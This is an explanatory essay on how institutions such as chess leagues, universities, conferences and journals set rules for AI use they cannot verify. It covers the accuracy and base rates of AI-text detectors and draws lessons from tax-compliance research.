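# When to Permit and When to Prohibit AI Use That Cannot Be Verified

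## What does it mean to permit and channel an AI use that cannot be verified?

An AI use is unverifiable when the institution that sets the rules cannot establish that it happened well enough to justify a penalty, even if it sometimes suspects it. Correspondence chess, in which distant opponents take days over each move, is a simple case. The CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, runs its games on a web server and typically gives players thirty days for every ten moves. In its "Traditional" events, players may consult books and databases of old games but may not take moves from an engine, a program that suggests moves and now plays far better than any human. The tournament director sees a dated list of moves. A strong move looks the same on that list whether the player found it in a weekend of analysis or copied it from an engine in ten seconds.

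Anyone can now ask a language model such as ChatGPT for competent prose, but a lecturer marking a take-home essay or an editor reading a manuscript sees only the finished text. Their institutions still need a rule about AI use, even though they will often be unable to tell who has followed it.

### The options

To permit and channel an AI use is to allow it but attach conditions that steer it. Prohibiting the use means forbidding it and punishing it when found. Permitting it without conditions means treating AI as most offices treat a calculator, where nobody asks whether an employee used one.

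Written policies rarely permit AI use unconditionally. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian university policies, classified 300 pairings of a university with a test case and found none in which the written rules clearly permitted the use. Many of the universities encouraged students to use AI, but only if a teacher approved it or the student acknowledged it. Bans are also uncommon. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, coded 55 policy documents, most of them from universities. Four prohibited AI by default, 24 permitted it with limits and 14 left the matter to staff. Ansari selected the documents by hand, with a lean towards Britain, and they record stated policy, which may differ from classroom practice.

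Some policies mix the options by setting a default and allowing exceptions. According to *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026), Oxford bans generative AI in work that counts towards a final mark unless someone has explicitly allowed it, while Berkeley has no such ban and leaves the decision to the instructor. If an instructor doesn't mention AI, the university's default therefore prohibits its use in such work at Oxford but not at Berkeley.

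Institutions that channel AI use do it mainly with five instruments:

1. Disclosure: the organisers of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, required authors in 2026 to declare any use of a language model.
2. A supervised zone: the University of Sydney, in *Using artificial intelligence tools responsibly*, allows AI in "open" assessments, which students do unsupervised, and generally bars it from "secure" ones, which they do under supervision.
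3. A choice between rule sets: the CCLA runs "Advanced" events, in which players may consult engines, alongside its Traditional ones.
4. Responsibility for errors: arXiv, the server on which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, as CERN Courier (2026) reported.
5. Changed scoring: ICCF (2026), the International Correspondence Chess Federation, lets organisers break ties by how well each player predicted the opponent's moves.

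These measures differ in how much they depend on people's honesty. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu distinguish "discursive" policies, which only communicate rules to students, from structural ones, which redesign the task. In the definition that Duke Kunshan University quotes, the success of a discursive measure "depends entirely on student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance". Disclosure rules and bans on AI in homework are discursive, while a supervised exam is structural because it makes cheating hard.

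Channelling AI use does not by itself solve an institution's verification problem. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reaches this conclusion about peer review. A conference that lets reviewers polish their prose with a model, but not form their opinions with one, has replaced the distinction between use and non-use with another it cannot verify, and arguably a finer one. The same paper acknowledges that a complete ban also works badly, because enforcement by detector mostly catches careless people and pushes determined ones towards better evasion.

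An institution that holds authors responsible for errors does not have to prove that they used a model, or how much. arXiv's moderators look for evidence in the paper itself, such as citations to papers that do not exist or a stray remark from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The offence is failing to check the paper. This approach misses authors who delete the stray remark and check the references, whatever else the model wrote. Times Higher Education, in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), reported that research-integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale.

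Changing how games are scored does not require detecting engine use. Under the federation's tiebreak, the organiser fixes a stretch of the game, and on each move within it a player must also enter at least one conditional move, a reply to the answer the player expects. If the opponent gives that answer, the player earns a point. If the game is drawn, the player with more of these points gets the tiebreak credit, and Black gets it if they are level. If someone wins the game, the winner gets the credit regardless of points. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes an experimental tournament of thirteen players and 78 games that gives drawn games unequal values. Both schemes are designed for players who all have engines, and try to reward something on which the players can still differ.

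Offering a choice of rules works partly by sorting people. ICML, another machine-learning conference, gave its 2026 reviewers two policies. Policy A banned language models. Policy B allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review, but not for judging the paper. Reviewers stated a preference, and authors could require that only Policy A reviewers handle their work. People who want to use AI thus have a permitted way to do so, and those who remain under the ban are presumably more willing to obey it. The chess league applies the same logic to punishment, since a player it excludes from Traditional events for using an engine may still enter Advanced ones. Policy A is still a ban, however, and nobody monitors reviewers working at home.

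### Verifiable enough for what?

Whether an institution can verify a use depends on what it means to do with the finding. Suppose that, on the evidence, the probability that a student broke the rule is *p*. Penalising a guilty student is worth *B* to the university, and penalising an innocent one does harm *H*. The penalty does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when

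*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

A wrongful warning may do about as much harm as a rightful one does good (*H* ≈ *B*), in which case a warning is justified when *p*, the probability that the student used AI, exceeds 0.5. If a wrongful expulsion is nineteen times as bad as a rightful one is good, *p* must exceed 0.95 to justify expulsion. An essay for which the evidence gives 0.7 therefore justifies a warning but not expulsion, so the same AI use is verifiable for the purpose of a warning but not for expulsion.

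Detection probability, the chance that someone who breaks the rule is caught with evidence good enough to act on, therefore depends partly on the penalty. Earlier economic models let the authorities choose the size of a fine and the likelihood of imposing it separately, and so tended to recommend rare inspections with the heaviest possible fines. Andreoni (1991) showed in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* that if courts convict only when no reasonable doubt remains, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. A university that catches few students cannot simply make up for it by expelling those it does catch.

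Existing rulebooks mostly follow this pattern. The University of Adelaide's *Determining The Outcome* asks integrity officers to decide whether misconduct is more likely than not, but calls for "highly probative evidence" before they impose the more severe penalties. Its outcomes range from counselling and resubmission to a misconduct tribunal. In England and Wales, the OIA, the independent body that reviews students' complaints, puts the burden of proof on the university in its *Casework note* on AI and expects the university to explain why no lesser penalty would have been suitable. The CCLA requires "clear and convincing" proof from the complaining player. After a first finding, the offender loses the game and any prize and spends a year on probation. A second finding within that year brings exclusion from Traditional events for another year. arXiv, whose first penalty is heavy, acts only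 on "incontrovertible evidence".

According to a judgment quoted by the University of Cambridge, the standard of proof in English civil law stays the same however serious the allegation, but an improbable event needs stronger evidence. Serious wrongs are usually rare, so allegations of them tend to need stronger evidence anyway. AI use could be an exception, because if it is commonplace, an allegation of it needs less evidence than an allegation of something unusual, however severe the penalty.

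The institution can also influence how much evidence exists. In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) describe four situations in academic publishing, in which a conference has only the text, the text with a structured declaration, the text with records from an approved tool, or a largely complete view of how someone produced it. A conference with only the text can do no more than estimate whether AI was used, and detectors produce both false positives and false negatives, whereas a trusted log lets it check directly. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose matching the response to the evidence, from a request for clarification up to a sanction, and requiring more proof at each step.

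Their examples also show how little a reader may be able to learn from a text about whether someone broke the rule. A reviewer who writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English complies with most conference policies. Another reviewer breaks the rules by uploading the confidential paper to a public chatbot, then writes the whole review unaided. A detector of machine-written prose would flag the first reviewer instead of the second. Watching people work would settle such cases, but Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia regard logging a reviewer's keystrokes as a governance failure in its own right. So "cannot verify" nearly always means that verification would impose burdens, including a loss of privacy, that no one is willing to accept.

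### Output for its own sake, and output as evidence

Institutions want work for different reasons. A journal wants a sound paper. An exam or a contest uses the work as evidence of what a person knows and can do, often without help.

When an institution wants the output for its own sake, hidden AI use does harm only to the extent that it makes the output worse. Editors and referees can inspect the output for faults such as bad references. When the output serves as evidence of a person's ability, hidden use does harm even if the work is excellent, and better work misleads more. According to Ansari, a supervised exam or oral shows what a student can do unaided, while an open essay shows the quality of work the student can produce with the available tools. If a transcript reports both as a single mark, an employer cannot tell which of the two the mark reflects.

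An unenforceable ban can be worse than useless for an examiner, because if students break it unnoticed, those who read the marks still assume that everyone kept it. In its 2024 *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, the University of Sydney concluded that any unenforceable restriction damages an assessment's validity, meaning its capacity to show what it claims to show. Sydney has since gone further than most by not allowing teachers to ban or restrict AI in open assessments, according to its slides.

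One objection is that Sydney also requires students to acknowledge their AI use in open work, which it cannot verify either. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks. A missing acknowledgement does not much mislead readers about a student's ability if they already assume that students had AI, but every breach of a ban misleads readers who assume that students worked without it. A better objection is that Sydney's argument depends on a good many students breaking the ban. If nearly all of them obeyed it unwatched, the marks would roughly reflect what students can do without AI.

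Many institutions want both a good text and evidence of a person's own work. A conference wants useful reviews, but ICML also aims to keep human assessment a crucial part of reviewing, so a good review written by a model would meet only one of these aims. Journals want sound papers, but hiring committees read a list of papers as evidence about the person who wrote them. Universities also want students to learn, which writing an essay is supposed to help them do. Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product* (2026) distinguishes texts that are products from texts that are means to something very different, and finds few clear examples of pure products, tentatively suggesting user manuals and the small print in contracts. Rules can treat learning like evidence, because AI can improve an essay without the student learning anything.

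### Four places to look

Correspondence chess shows what happens to a contest of skill once assistance is legal and far stronger than the contestants, because its world federation requires every rated event to allow computers and each game leaves a complete record of moves and a result. Universities are useful because they can run supervised and unsupervised regimes side by side for the same students. Journals, and the conferences that serve the same purpose in computer science, mostly value the output for itself and rely on authors to disclose AI use and take responsibility for the work, so they are the natural place to find out whether people disclose.

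Tax is a useful comparison because tax authorities have long depended on what people report about themselves, and economists have closely studied who reports honestly and why. The comparison is limited, though, because earning income is legal and the offence is misreporting it, whereas under a ban on AI the use itself is the offence. A taxpayer who hides a second job therefore resembles an author who leaves out a required AI declaration much more than a chess player who consults an engine in a Traditional game. Tax authorities also receive third-party reports, such as wage records from employers, while lecturers receive no record of what students ask chatbots.

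## How reliably can an institution tell that AI was used?

Without a record of what people ask chatbots, an institution can look for evidence of AI use in the finished text, or in evidence of how it was written, such as drafts, software logs, and the author's answers to questions. It can also supervise the work, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct the process afterwards. The finished text is the easiest evidence to collect, and most of the research is about it.

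### What the finished text shows

Experienced readers recognise AI prose better than chance, though not by much. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero, a commercial detector, had classed as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers rated the one classed as AI-written as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. Because nobody knows for certain who wrote the essays, the 70% figure measures the officers' agreement with GPTZero rather than their accuracy.

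Some AI detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, on the theory that machine prose is more predictable than human prose. Others, such as the commercial tool Pangram, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags a text. A lower threshold catches more AI text but raises the false positive rate, the share of human-written work that the detector flags.

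Detectors owe much of their bad reputation to a 2023 test. As *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and at least one detector flagged every essay but two. Some free tools are still that inaccurate. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had written before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. When a human editor polished the manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%.

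The best commercial detectors are far more accurate than open-source ones. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, proposed that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest error rate it will accept, and then compare detectors under it. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% false positives without losing accuracy. A brief on the study from BFI, a University of Chicago institute, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI-generated.

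Later tests found few false positives. The research group Epoch AI tested three detectors in June 2026 on 495 passages that established writers had published before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from an early control period. In applications from before ChatGPT, each with five essays, Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants and Pangram from 0.3%. The rate was no higher among international applicants or those who had submitted English test scores, the group that detectors wrongly flagged most often in 2023.

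None of these tests used ordinary undergraduate coursework. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* cites a study of 160 real student assignments that found no false positives, but a sample of that size would show no false positives about one time in five even if the true rate were 1%.

Detectors catch AI text less reliably when the model has been given elaborate instructions. In Epoch AI's test, no detector missed more than two of 297 passages written from a simple request, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 such passages in a smaller check. When Epoch AI gave the models more elaborate instructions, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones.

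Detection also depends on which model was used. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite abstracts from the journal PNAS. Pangram flagged just 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the model. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained only on a company's earlier models could catch over 99% of one model's rewrites but only 3.8% of its successor's. The largest drops in detection coincided with the largest changes in vocabulary from one model to the next.

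Covering every model at once did not make detection reliable. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors side by side and counted a flag from any of them, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites. Published accuracy figures also go out of date. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested.

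Detectors may also flag AI editing that an institution allows. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a model refined the prose of these and of 336 recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues treat this refining as a stand-in for the help that many guidelines allow, which would make the flags unjust. But their instruction let the model rewrite a whole abstract, which some institutions would forbid. When the organisers of a track at NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, tested AI proofreading and light copy-editing on ten short passages, Pangram flagged none. Detectors may well be able to distinguish proofreading from wholesale drafting, but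 rules often set the limit somewhere between the two.

### What a flag is worth

A false positive rate is the chance that an innocent essay gets a flag. An accused student needs to know something else, the chance that a flagged essay is innocent, which also depends on how many essays used AI and how many of those the detector catches. If a share *q* of essays used AI, and the detector catches a share *c* of them and flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are wrong is

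(1 − *q*)*f* / [(1 − *q*)*f* + *qc*].

If students used AI on 300 of 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 240 essays correctly and 7 wrongly. If students edit the text and the catch rate drops to 20%, the detector will still flag 7 essays wrongly but only 60 correctly.

| Catch rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
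|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 240 | 7 | 3% |
| 20% | 1% | 60 | 7 | 10% |
| 80% | 4% | 240 | 28 | 10% |
| 20% | 4% | 60 | 28 | 32% |

A detector that misses more AI use therefore provides weaker evidence against the students it does flag. If expulsion requires 95% certainty, a flag alone would meet that standard at a false positive rate of 1% and a catch rate of 80%, but not if the catch rate fell to 20%. The lack of a flag doesn't show that a student avoided AI either. At the 20% catch rate, 240 of the 933 unflagged essays were written with AI.

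A detector's flag is weaker evidence of a violation when violations are rare. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia imagine a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant submissions. If 5% of submissions break the rule, the detector flags 800 of them and 190 compliant ones. If 1% do, it flags 160 of them and 198 compliant ones, so most of the flags are false.

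Small error rates also add up over many essays. If errors are random, a student who submits 40 honest essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag at a false positive rate of 1%, and a 0.8% chance at the 0.02% that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram. Errors probably aren't random, though. If they depend on a student's writing style, fewer students are wrongly flagged, but those students are flagged repeatedly.

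### Must a useful detector accuse innocent students?

Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that some students naturally write much as models do. A detector that sees only one finished text therefore cannot catch much AI text without wrongly accusing some of these students, however well it is engineered.

The argument compares the range of texts that a student might write for a task with the range that a model might produce. The "total variation distance" between them is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector's chance of flagging the student's honest work can fall short of its chance of flagging the model's by no more than this distance. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI texts and a student's writing lies at a distance of 0.05 from the model's. The detector must then flag at least 75% of that student's honest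 essays. If one student in ten writes like this, the false positive rate across all students is at least 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5%. In general,

average false positive rate ≥ *π*(*β* − *δ*),

where *β* is the detector's catch rate and *π* is the share of students whose writing lies within distance *δ* of the model's. The same reasoning limits a university that wants to protect every individual. If no student may face a false positive rate above 1%, and the student closest to the model is 0.05 away, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI texts.

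The proof is correct, but it assumes that the detector knows nothing about the student's other work and that each text is either human or AI. Whether the result matters in practice depends on how many students write very much like a model, which nobody has measured. Garland calls the one-in-ten figure illustrative but regards 5% to 20% as plausible at diverse universities, largely because of the 2023 TOEFL result. That inference is weak because false accusations can have causes other than overlap. Overlap does force a detector to make them, but a poor detector also flags people whose writing a better one could tell apart from a model's.

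The inequality also implies that the overlap, *π*, can be no larger than the false positive rate divided by (*β* − *δ*). In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram caught 93.5% of the rewrites by the model it detected most easily. Its false positive rate was 0.02%, with an upper confidence limit of 0.11%. Even at the upper limit, at most about one author in 800 could write abstracts within a distance of 0.05 of that model's. Near-total overlap with that model therefore seems very rare in published scientific prose. It may be more common among first-year students summarising an article in a second language, and Garland expects overlap to be greatest on narrowly specified tasks of that sort.

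Garland's practical advice doesn't depend on the size of the overlap. Before using a detector, a university should test it on work known to be human, separately for each group of students and each type of task, and restrict its use wherever the error rate is too high.

### Testing for a breach of the rule

Even a perfect detector of machine prose would not show whether an author broke a rule that allows some AI help. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia therefore proposed in September 2026 that detectors test whether the author worked in a way that the policy permits or prohibits, instead of the usual test of whether a human or a model wrote the text. Such a detector would take the policy as an input, together with the text and any drafts, logs or declarations. The usual test is the special case in which the policy bans all AI-generated content.

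A tool might report a 0.38 probability of prohibited drafting instead of "AI detected", and warn that its estimates are unreliable for reviews under 300 words. It could also return "insufficient evidence". An accused reviewer can dispute a report like this more easily than a bare score. The institution would have to decide in advance how many compliant people it is willing to flag.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose evaluating detection tools with recipes for producing text instead of fixed collections of text. A researcher starts from a human draft, applies a permitted process, such as grammar correction, or a prohibited one, such as having a model write the review, and measures how often the tool flags the results of each. The researcher reruns the recipes when a new model comes out, which would help with the turnover that Nakajima and Mizuno describe. However, the recipes don't give a tool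 any more evidence to work from. A corrected review and a machine-written one may read alike, and a tool that has only the text would then often have to abstain.

NeurIPS did something similar in 2026 for its position papers, which argue for a point of view. Its policy allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Pangram normally divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, flags those it classifies as containing AI text, and scores the paper by the share it flags. A flagged window may be mostly human-written, so the organisers switched to windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also tested 12 kinds of AI use on sample passages, sorted by whether the policy allowed them.

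The organisers rejected 178 of 969 papers without a normal right of appeal. For 77 of these, a score of at least 90% from the detector, Pangram, was enough. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had some further mark against them, such as an author with several solo submissions. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied or not declared AI use. Pangram's record on purely human work supports these decisions, since none of 159 papers from a comparable conference in 2022 scored 50% or more. There is more doubt about authors who had a model heavily rework their own sentences, which the organisers classed as borderline, because ten sample passages are thin evidence of how often Pangram flags such work.

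### What universities do about detectors

Universities that mention detectors have mostly declined to rely on them. Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari coded in a November 2026 review, 32 are silent on detection. Of the other 23, 16 avoid or ban detectors and five accept a score only as one indication among others. One relies on invigilation or locked-down computers, and one, from United Arab Emirates University, requires staff to run detectors. About ten of the 55 documents are publishers' policies and nine come from King's College London, so these figures don't show how many universities take each position.

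Ansari sees near-consensus against detection, citing the TOEFL study and another 2023 test in which none of 14 tools reached 80% accuracy. Those results don't describe the best current tools. According to Do, Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector after calculating that a 1% error rate would mean about 750 wrong flags among the 75,000 papers it had checked in a year. An error rate of 0.02% would mean 15 wrong flags among the same number of papers.

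Other objections to detectors have held up better. The Oxford e-Research Centre quotes a 2026 analysis by Bassett and colleagues, who point out that in an individual case a false positive looks exactly like a true one. Researchers can measure a detector's error rate on old texts, but a lecturer cannot tell from the score which students it has wrongly flagged. The centre also cites Australian news reports that about 6,000 students were accused based on detector results, and that many of the accusations proved wrong. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that most detectors struggle with essays that a person and a model wrote together. It still favours training and responsible use over banning detectors, with institutions rather than individual lecturers setting the terms.

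### Process and supervision

Drafts can show that the author had the ideas before a model changed the text, which no detector can show. NeurIPS gave authors a chance to prove this for 123 papers that scored between 80% and 90%. They had to supply a version history marking the text before AI, the text just after the heaviest AI edits and the final paper, and to show that the model had added nothing of substance. This method disadvantages honest people who kept no versions because nobody had told them to. Ansari treats drafts from unsupervised work as support for other evidence, because drafts alone don't establish who did the reasoning.

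Logs are firmer evidence of AI use, but they cover only the tool that keeps them. According to Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, reviewers for the main part of NeurIPS may use only a model that the conference has approved, and only on certain papers. A log from that model proves what a reviewer did with it, but not whether the reviewer also used another. One 2026 conference hid phrases in papers to expose reviewers who passed them to a model. These phrases can also prove only that a reviewer gave a particular paper to a model.

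Questioning tests whether an author understands the work, which is often what a university wants to know. It is weaker evidence of AI use, because a student may study a machine-written essay until they can defend it, and a student who wrote their own essay may freeze when asked about it. Ansari found that 21 of the 55 documents invoke oral or process checks, but warns that these checks take a lot of staff time and can disadvantage non-native speakers and students who need accommodations. Interviewing the students who wrote 1,000 essays for 15 minutes each would take 250 hours. Questioning only the 67 students a detector would flag, at the 20% catch rate and 1% false positive rate, would take about 17 hours but leave 240 AI-assisted essays unexamined.

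Supervision prevents AI use more than it detects it. An invigilated exam is good evidence of what a student can do without help, though Ansari cites research showing that exams do not completely prevent cheating. He excludes remote proctoring, in which software or staff watch a student over a webcam, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence that it detects misconduct. An institution also cannot tell from an exam who wrote last month's essay, and rooms and invigilators cost money. Journals and conferences can hardly supervise months of research or a reviewer working at home, so they depend much more on what people tell them.

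## What does tax compliance show about rules that rest on self-reporting?

A taxpayer can falsify an income tax return, the tax authority audits few returns, and honest reporting costs the taxpayer money. Economists have therefore had to explain why many people report honestly as well as why others cheat.

### The taxpayer's gamble

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo set out the standard model in 1972. A person with income *W*, which the authority does not know, declares an amount *X* and pays tax on it at rate *t*. With probability *p* the authority audits the return and discovers the true income. The person then pays a penalty rate *f* on the hidden part, *W* − *X*, in place of the tax they avoided. They keep *W* − *tX* if there is no audit and *W* − *tX* − *f*(*W* − *X*) if there is one, and they choose *X* to maximise their expected utility,

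(1 − *p*)*U*(*W* − *tX*) + *pU*(*W* − *tX* − *f*(*W* − *X*)).

*U* measures what the money is worth to them. It rises more slowly as they get richer, so they dislike risk.

Suppose this person plans to declare everything and then considers hiding one dollar. Hiding it saves *t* for certain and costs *f* with probability *p*, so some evasion pays whenever

*pf* < *t*.

This condition holds even for people who dislike risk, because with only a dollar at stake even a cautious person goes by the average outcome. If the tax rate is 30% and the authority audits 2% of returns, the penalty rate must exceed 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, or 1,500% of the hidden income. Someone who hides $1,000 to save $300 in tax would have to face a penalty of more than $15,000.

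Dislike of risk affects how much people hide. Suppose a moderately cautious person, whose utility is the logarithm of their money, faces a penalty of 60% of hidden income, twice the tax. This person hides all their income if the audit probability is below about 29%, so at 2% they would declare nothing. They hide part of it between 29% and 50%, and declare everything only above 50%.

Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out in 1974 that many countries set the penalty as a multiple of the evaded tax instead of a share of the hidden income. If an evader who is caught pays *s* times the evaded tax, the penalty as a share of hidden income is *f* = *st*. The tax rate then cancels out, and evasion is profitable on average whenever *ps* < 1. At an audit rate of 2%, an evader would have to pay more than fifty times the evaded tax for the penalty to deter, which at a 30% tax rate is the same 1,500% of hidden income.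 The American penalty for civil fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax on top of the tax itself, so *s* is 1.75, and the penalty would deter a calculating taxpayer only if the chance of being caught were above 57%.

Yitzhaki's correction also changed the model's prediction about tax rates. In the original version, a higher rate could either increase or reduce evasion. In Yitzhaki's, a higher rate raises the gain from evasion and the penalty in proportion, so its main effect is to make the taxpayer poorer. If poorer people take fewer risks, as economists usually assume, they evade less. *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) reviews this research and reports that most studies find either that higher rates increase evasion or that the results are mixed.

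### Why do most people pay?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates in its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) that taxpayers paid 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time, far more than the model predicts.

People may comply because they overestimate the risk of an audit. Kirchler and colleagues argue that compliance depends on the probability people perceive, and that actual audit rates affect it only weakly. But the overestimate would have to be enormous. Under the American fraud penalty, a taxpayer who cared only about money would report honestly only if they believed the chance of getting caught was above 57%, however cautious they were.

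Another explanation is moral commitment. Kirchler and colleagues cite many studies in which the great majority of citizens are willing to pay. Compliance is also higher in Swiss cantons where citizens vote directly on the budget. This suggests that people pay more readily when they have a say in the spending, although the cantons differ in many other ways.

A third explanation is that most people have little opportunity to cheat. The model treats the audit rate as the chance of getting caught, but a salaried worker is far more likely to be caught than audited. The employer reports the wage to the authority, and a computer compares it with the return and detects any discrepancy without an audit. As *p* approaches 1, the condition for honesty becomes *f* > *t*, so a penalty slightly larger than the tax is enough. Withholding makes evasion even harder, because the employer pays the tax before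 the worker receives the money. The "voluntary" 85% includes this withheld tax, so it's a poor measure of people's willingness to comply.

### The Danish audit experiment

The best test of these explanations is a Danish field experiment described in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). Danish employers, banks and pension funds report most income directly to the tax authority, which fills in these amounts on each person's return and asks them to correct any errors and add anything missing.

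The researchers worked with the tax authority on a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Some letters said the authority would definitely audit the recipient, and others said it would audit half of the people who received them.

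The audits found that people had failed to declare about 42% of the income that only they reported, but 0.3% of the income that third parties reported. Third parties reported about 95% of Danish income, so overall evasion was only about 2%. Both the earlier audits and the threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected third-party-reported income, where there was almost nothing left to correct. Higher marginal tax rates increased evasion only slightly.

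Kleven and colleagues also found that the kind of income a person had predicted evasion far better than personal characteristics such as age, sex, marital status and church membership. This counts against the idea that Danes pay their taxes mainly because they are unusually honest, since the same population reported its wages almost perfectly but hid a large part of its other income.

Opportunity alone doesn't explain evasion, though, since people still declared 58% of the income that no one else reported. Some may have felt obliged to, and others may have declared a plausible amount to avoid attracting attention. Auditors miss some hidden income, so the true evasion rate was probably higher than 42%.

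### The American figures

IRS estimates for the United States show the same pattern. Taxpayers misreport 1% of wages, which employers both report and withhold tax from, and 6% of income such as interest and pensions, which third parties substantially report but do not withhold tax from. They misreport 55% of income that is subject to little or no third-party reporting, such as sole traders' profits. This last category of income accounts for a projected $179 billion of the $381 billion in individual income tax that Americans failed to report for 2022, while wages account for $9 billion.

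These rates come from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, and the IRS assumed that behaviour had not changed since. It also adjusted the figures statistically for evasion that auditors missed, so the 55% depends partly on a model. Johnson, who previously led the IRS's research division, notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that an update due in autumn 2025 is late. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* still gave the 2022 projection as the most recent.

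People who want to evade tax may choose cash trades, which would exaggerate the effect of reporting. Changes in reporting rules provide a check on this. From the 1987 tax year, the United States required taxpayers to give a Social Security number for most of the children they claimed as dependents, and the number of dependents claimed fell by about seven million. Congress had also changed much else in the tax code, so the new rule may not explain the whole fall. In São Paulo, the state government rewarded shoppers who asked for receipts showing their tax number, which gave it a record of sales from the customer's side. Joana Naritomi estimated that retailers' reported revenue rose by at least 21% over four years.

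Third-party reporting on one part of a tax return can also shift cheating to another part. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied firms in Ecuador that had declared less revenue than third-party records implied. When the tax authority notified the firms of the gap, those that responded declared more revenue. They also declared higher costs, which no third party reported, and these offset about 96 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, so the authority collected almost no additional tax.

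### Power and trust

Kirchler and colleagues propose the "slippery slope" framework, which covers both taxpayers who weigh the costs and benefits of evasion and taxpayers who feel a duty to pay. "Power" is how capable taxpayers believe the authority is of detecting and punishing evasion. "Trust" is their general belief that the authority is benevolent and works for the common good. When both are low, people evade as much as they can. Greater power produces enforced compliance, in which people pay because evasion looks too costly. Greater trust produces voluntary compliance, in which they pay because they feel they should. Each gain in power or trust increases compliance by less than the one before.

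Two people may file identical returns for these different reasons. If the authority cuts its audits, the person who was calculating will start to hide income, while the person who trusts the authority will keep reporting it. In the framework, the authority's power therefore matters most when trust is low and hardly at all when trust is very high.

An authority's power can also change how much taxpayers trust it. Honest taxpayers may take frequent audits as a sign that the authority suspects them, or they may be reassured to see it catch cheats. A taxpayer who has lost trust may see a routine audit as hostile and feel entitled to hide money. The authority then audits more thoroughly, which the taxpayer takes as proof of unfair treatment. Kirchler and colleagues think the reverse process, in which trust leads to more trust, is much harder to start, because trust is easier to lose than to gain.

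Fines can backfire in the same way. Very small fines make the authority look weak, while very large ones, or fines for honest mistakes under unclear laws, seem unjust and encourage evaders to recover what they lost.

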